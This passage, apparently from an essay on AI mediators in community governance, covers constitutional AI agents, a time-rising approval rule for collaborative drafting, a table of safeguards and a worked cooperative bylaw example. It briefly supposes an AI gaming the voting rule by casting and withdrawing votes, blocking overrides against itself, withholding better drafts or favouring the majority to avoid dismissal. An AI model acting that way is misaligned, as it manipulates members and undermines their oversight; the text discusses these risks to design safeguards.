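Nathan Schneider, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado Boulder, would give AI a much larger role. Most online groups leave power with whoever controls the server. *Modular Politics* (Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues, 2021) proposed software modules for elections, juries and other procedures that a community could combine. Such software follows fixed rules that nobody can bend, but it proved hard to build and people learned to exploit it.

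In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider now reluctantly suggests that each community write a constitution in plain language and give it to an AI agent with administrator powers. The agent would run votes, apply the rules and interpret them in the community's spirit, and a supermajority could override it. This goes well beyond mediation because the agent would carry out decisions as well as help make them.

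Schneider hopes that a well-written constitution could compensate for biases in the underlying model. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a slant despite clear instructions, which is a reason to doubt this. The override would also need its own simple software, because it can't serve as a check on the agent if the agent counts the votes against itself.

On Consenz, a platform from Israel, members decide the wording of every paragraph by suggesting edits and voting on them. Edits with enough approval enter the draft automatically, according to Project Catalyst, a funding programme for the Cardano blockchain. Early users listed in a proposal on Lido Nation include protest movements agreeing on demands and school staff writing teaching guidelines during the pandemic.

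Finanser and Talmon (2025), in *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing*, analyse a generalised version. They count a member as satisfied to the extent that the document includes the paragraphs she approved and leaves out those she rejected. They prove that no rule can both always maximise total satisfaction and guarantee that the text eventually stops changing, because later votes can always reverse earlier ones.

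Their compromise is a bar that rises over time. If a share *x* of voters approve a paragraph and members have taken *t* actions so far, the paragraph's score is

*x* · *e*^(−*αt*(1 − *x*)),

and it belongs in the document if the score is at least one half. With the strictness *α* set at 0.1, a paragraph needs 50% approval at the start, about 75% after 16 actions and about 89% after 50.

An AI could take part as one more author under this rule, but it could also abuse the rule. Every vote on any paragraph counts as an action, so a program that kept casting and withdrawing votes would raise the support that every paragraph needs and push out those with moderate support. Finanser and Talmon tested their rules only on simulated members. They also leave for later the problem that two approved paragraphs can contradict each other.

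### Safeguards and what they cost

Some safeguards a group could adopt come directly from the literature, while others are inferences from evidence about agenda power and bias.

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | Main cost | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member sponsors each AI draft | Nobody answers for the text | Useful drafts may find no sponsor | Shapiro and Talmon |
| Members' own drafts stay on the ballot | Members can only accept or reject the AI's text | More to read | Fish and colleagues |
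| Several mediators compete | One drafter's habits decide the result | More drafts and higher bills | Inference from agenda-setting theory |
| The group publishes prompts and discarded drafts | The mediator withholds a better text | Loss of privacy | X publishes its prompts; publishing drafts is an inference |
| The group discloses AI authorship | Members misjudge where a text came from | Unclear labels for mixed texts | OECD and X |
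| Dissenters attach a statement | A popular text hides a dispute | A longer document | Inference from Weinberg and from work on summaries |
| The group can dismiss the mediator | The operator's values go unchallenged | Lost time, and possible obstruction | Inference from Stulberg and Schneider |
| Someone compares results with groups that have no mediator | A bias that all mediators share | Needs many groups | Literature on neutrality |

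Sponsorship works only if the sponsor understands the draft. Shapiro and Talmon's five admissibility conditions don't ensure that, so a group could also ask the sponsor to explain the draft to a meeting in their own words. An elected officer could sponsor drafts that might help people who would rather not speak up, such as members behind on their fees.

The record of Community Notes supports continuing to accept human drafts, since people write notes on posts that no AI has covered. But allowing people to submit drafts doesn't ensure that those drafts get enough ratings, and most notes proposed there never do. A small group could keep its list of drafts short by requiring a few signatures for each one.

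Letting anyone supply an AI does not guarantee competition. X accepts notes from anyone's AI writer, but X's own AI still writes most of the successful ones. A group might do better to appoint two mediators built on different models, telling one to seek the most votes and the other to help whichever side gains least. Even then, the two may share biases, as models from different companies tend to.

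Public instructions helped Tsirtsis and colleagues explain Grok's lean on abortion posts, and the full prompts of Community Writer, X's own AI note writer, are also public. Discarded drafts are riskier to share, because in a small group a draft that exempts "members caring for a parent with dementia" may identify someone. A trusted person would have to edit the drafts before the group sees them, and do so before the vote, while members can still revive one.

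X labels AI notes on the form that raters use, and Li and Bakker's AI notes still earned better ratings than human notes. A label evidently doesn't prevent a good text from being rated well, although nobody knows how the same notes would have been rated without one. Warnings didn't protect users of biased writing assistants, so a label probably won't protect readers from a persuasive text either.

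Dissenters should write the attached statement of their view themselves, because a mediator that has oversimplified it once may do so again. Community Notes has no comparable way to show dissent, so ordinary readers never see notes that fail to be rated helpful. However, attaching a statement may make the majority feel it has done enough for the people who lost.

Weinberg warns that public bodies often depend on private suppliers, who can change a system without asking them, and that these bodies rarely use their right to inspect it. He wants a serious audit before any contract is renewed. A small group can get a similar effect by appointing its mediator for one task only. If dismissal takes a majority, a mediator that favours the majority is safe from dismissal, so it makes sense to let a third of the members suspend it. That minority could use the power to obstruct a change, but the only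 effect of a suspension would be that people do the drafting again.

Comparing mediated groups with unmediated ones is the hardest safeguard to carry out. Li and Bakker had 108,169 ratings, but differences in timing still made their AI-written notes look worse than notes written by people. A federation of cooperatives could make the comparison by giving a mediator to a randomly chosen half of the members' groups that want one and making the other half wait a year.

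### A cooperative amends its bylaw

Suppose a food cooperative's bylaws require each of its 200 members to work a three-hour shift every month, but many miss their shifts. The board wants to change the rule with help from an AI mediator. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

The members first vote on a one-page mandate for the mediator. The mandate names the model and version, sets out the instructions, and makes the secretary answerable for what the mediator does. It also fixes how the cooperative will choose among drafts, keeps the old rule if the vote fails, and ends the mediator's appointment after this amendment. Before the vote, the secretary runs the label-swapping test of neutrality, using members who work every shift and members who miss some as the two sides. The first warning sign would be the board calling these matters technical and settling them itself.

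Next, each member writes a few lines without help, and then the mediator interviews them. The mediator also needs to know the cooperative's history. Cho, Zachry and McDonald argue in *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) that a mediator must understand a group's culture and people as well as its arguments. Wikipedia editors told them that AI summaries of disputes often missed things that mattered to their community. The secretary therefore gives the mediator the minutes of past meetings, which include an old promise to disabled members.

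If 150 of 200 people reply and most of the other 50 are night workers, the secretary should phone them before any drafting starts. Each person who replied can check what the mediator recorded. A lack of corrections may mean only that nobody checked, so the secretary also phones 15 of them at random and reads their records back to them.

The mediator then writes its drafts and keeps them all. Two of them get sponsors. One would let members pay $40 instead of working a shift, and the other would let them work extra hours in advance and use them later. Ten members write a rival text whose only change is to exempt carers and people over 70. The cooperative should worry if the mediator's drafts differ only in wording, or if each round of objections makes them vaguer.

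The shift coordinator and the treasurer can check a draft for vagueness by separately applying it to the same cases, such as a member who saves up 12 hours and then goes on parental leave. If their answers differ, the draft isn't ready.

The members then meet for an evening without the AI. The sponsors explain their drafts, and people who would lose from a change can question people who would gain. A sponsor who can't answer without consulting a chatbot probably doesn't understand her own proposal. The mandate guarantees the right to amend the drafts until a week before the ballot.

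On the ballot, members mark every draft they prefer to the current rule. Of the 160 voters, 100 worked all their shifts last year and 60 did not. The two groups get different coloured ballots, so their votes can be counted separately without revealing names.

| Draft | Support among the 100 who worked every shift | Support among the other 60 | Total | Support in the less favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
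| Pay instead of working | 48 | 56 | 104 | 48% |
| Work hours in advance | 68 | 50 | 118 | 68% |
| Exempt carers and over-70s | 92 | 28 | 120 | 47% |

Two-thirds of 160 is 107 votes, so the payment draft fails. The exemption has the most votes, but most of the people who struggle with the shifts don't want it. It would win if the mandate required the draft with the most support overall. The draft on saving up hours would win under a rule based on the idea behind Community Notes, which would select the draft with the most support in its less favourable group. If the board picked between these rules after seeing the count, it would in effect be picking the bylaw.

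The cooperative can't copy X's method exactly, because 200 people who vote a few times a year don't produce enough ratings to infer their viewpoints. It has to define the groups in advance, and members may object to the definition.

Suppose the mandate specified the second rule. The draft on saving up hours goes to a final yes-or-no vote against the old bylaw and passes by 121 to 39. Opponents think the new bylaw will leave the December shifts empty, and the secretary files their 150-word statement with it. She also has 20 randomly chosen members compare the adopted text with some of the discarded drafts. If most of them prefer a discarded draft, the next mandate should require the mediator to show more of its work.

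After a year, the cooperative counts its unfilled shifts, especially in December, and decides whether to amend the rule again. It should also count how many drafts in each round came from members. On Community Notes, the share of visible notes written by AI rose from less than a tenth to half within months, so a cooperative that changes its rules often would need to count drafts more than once a year.
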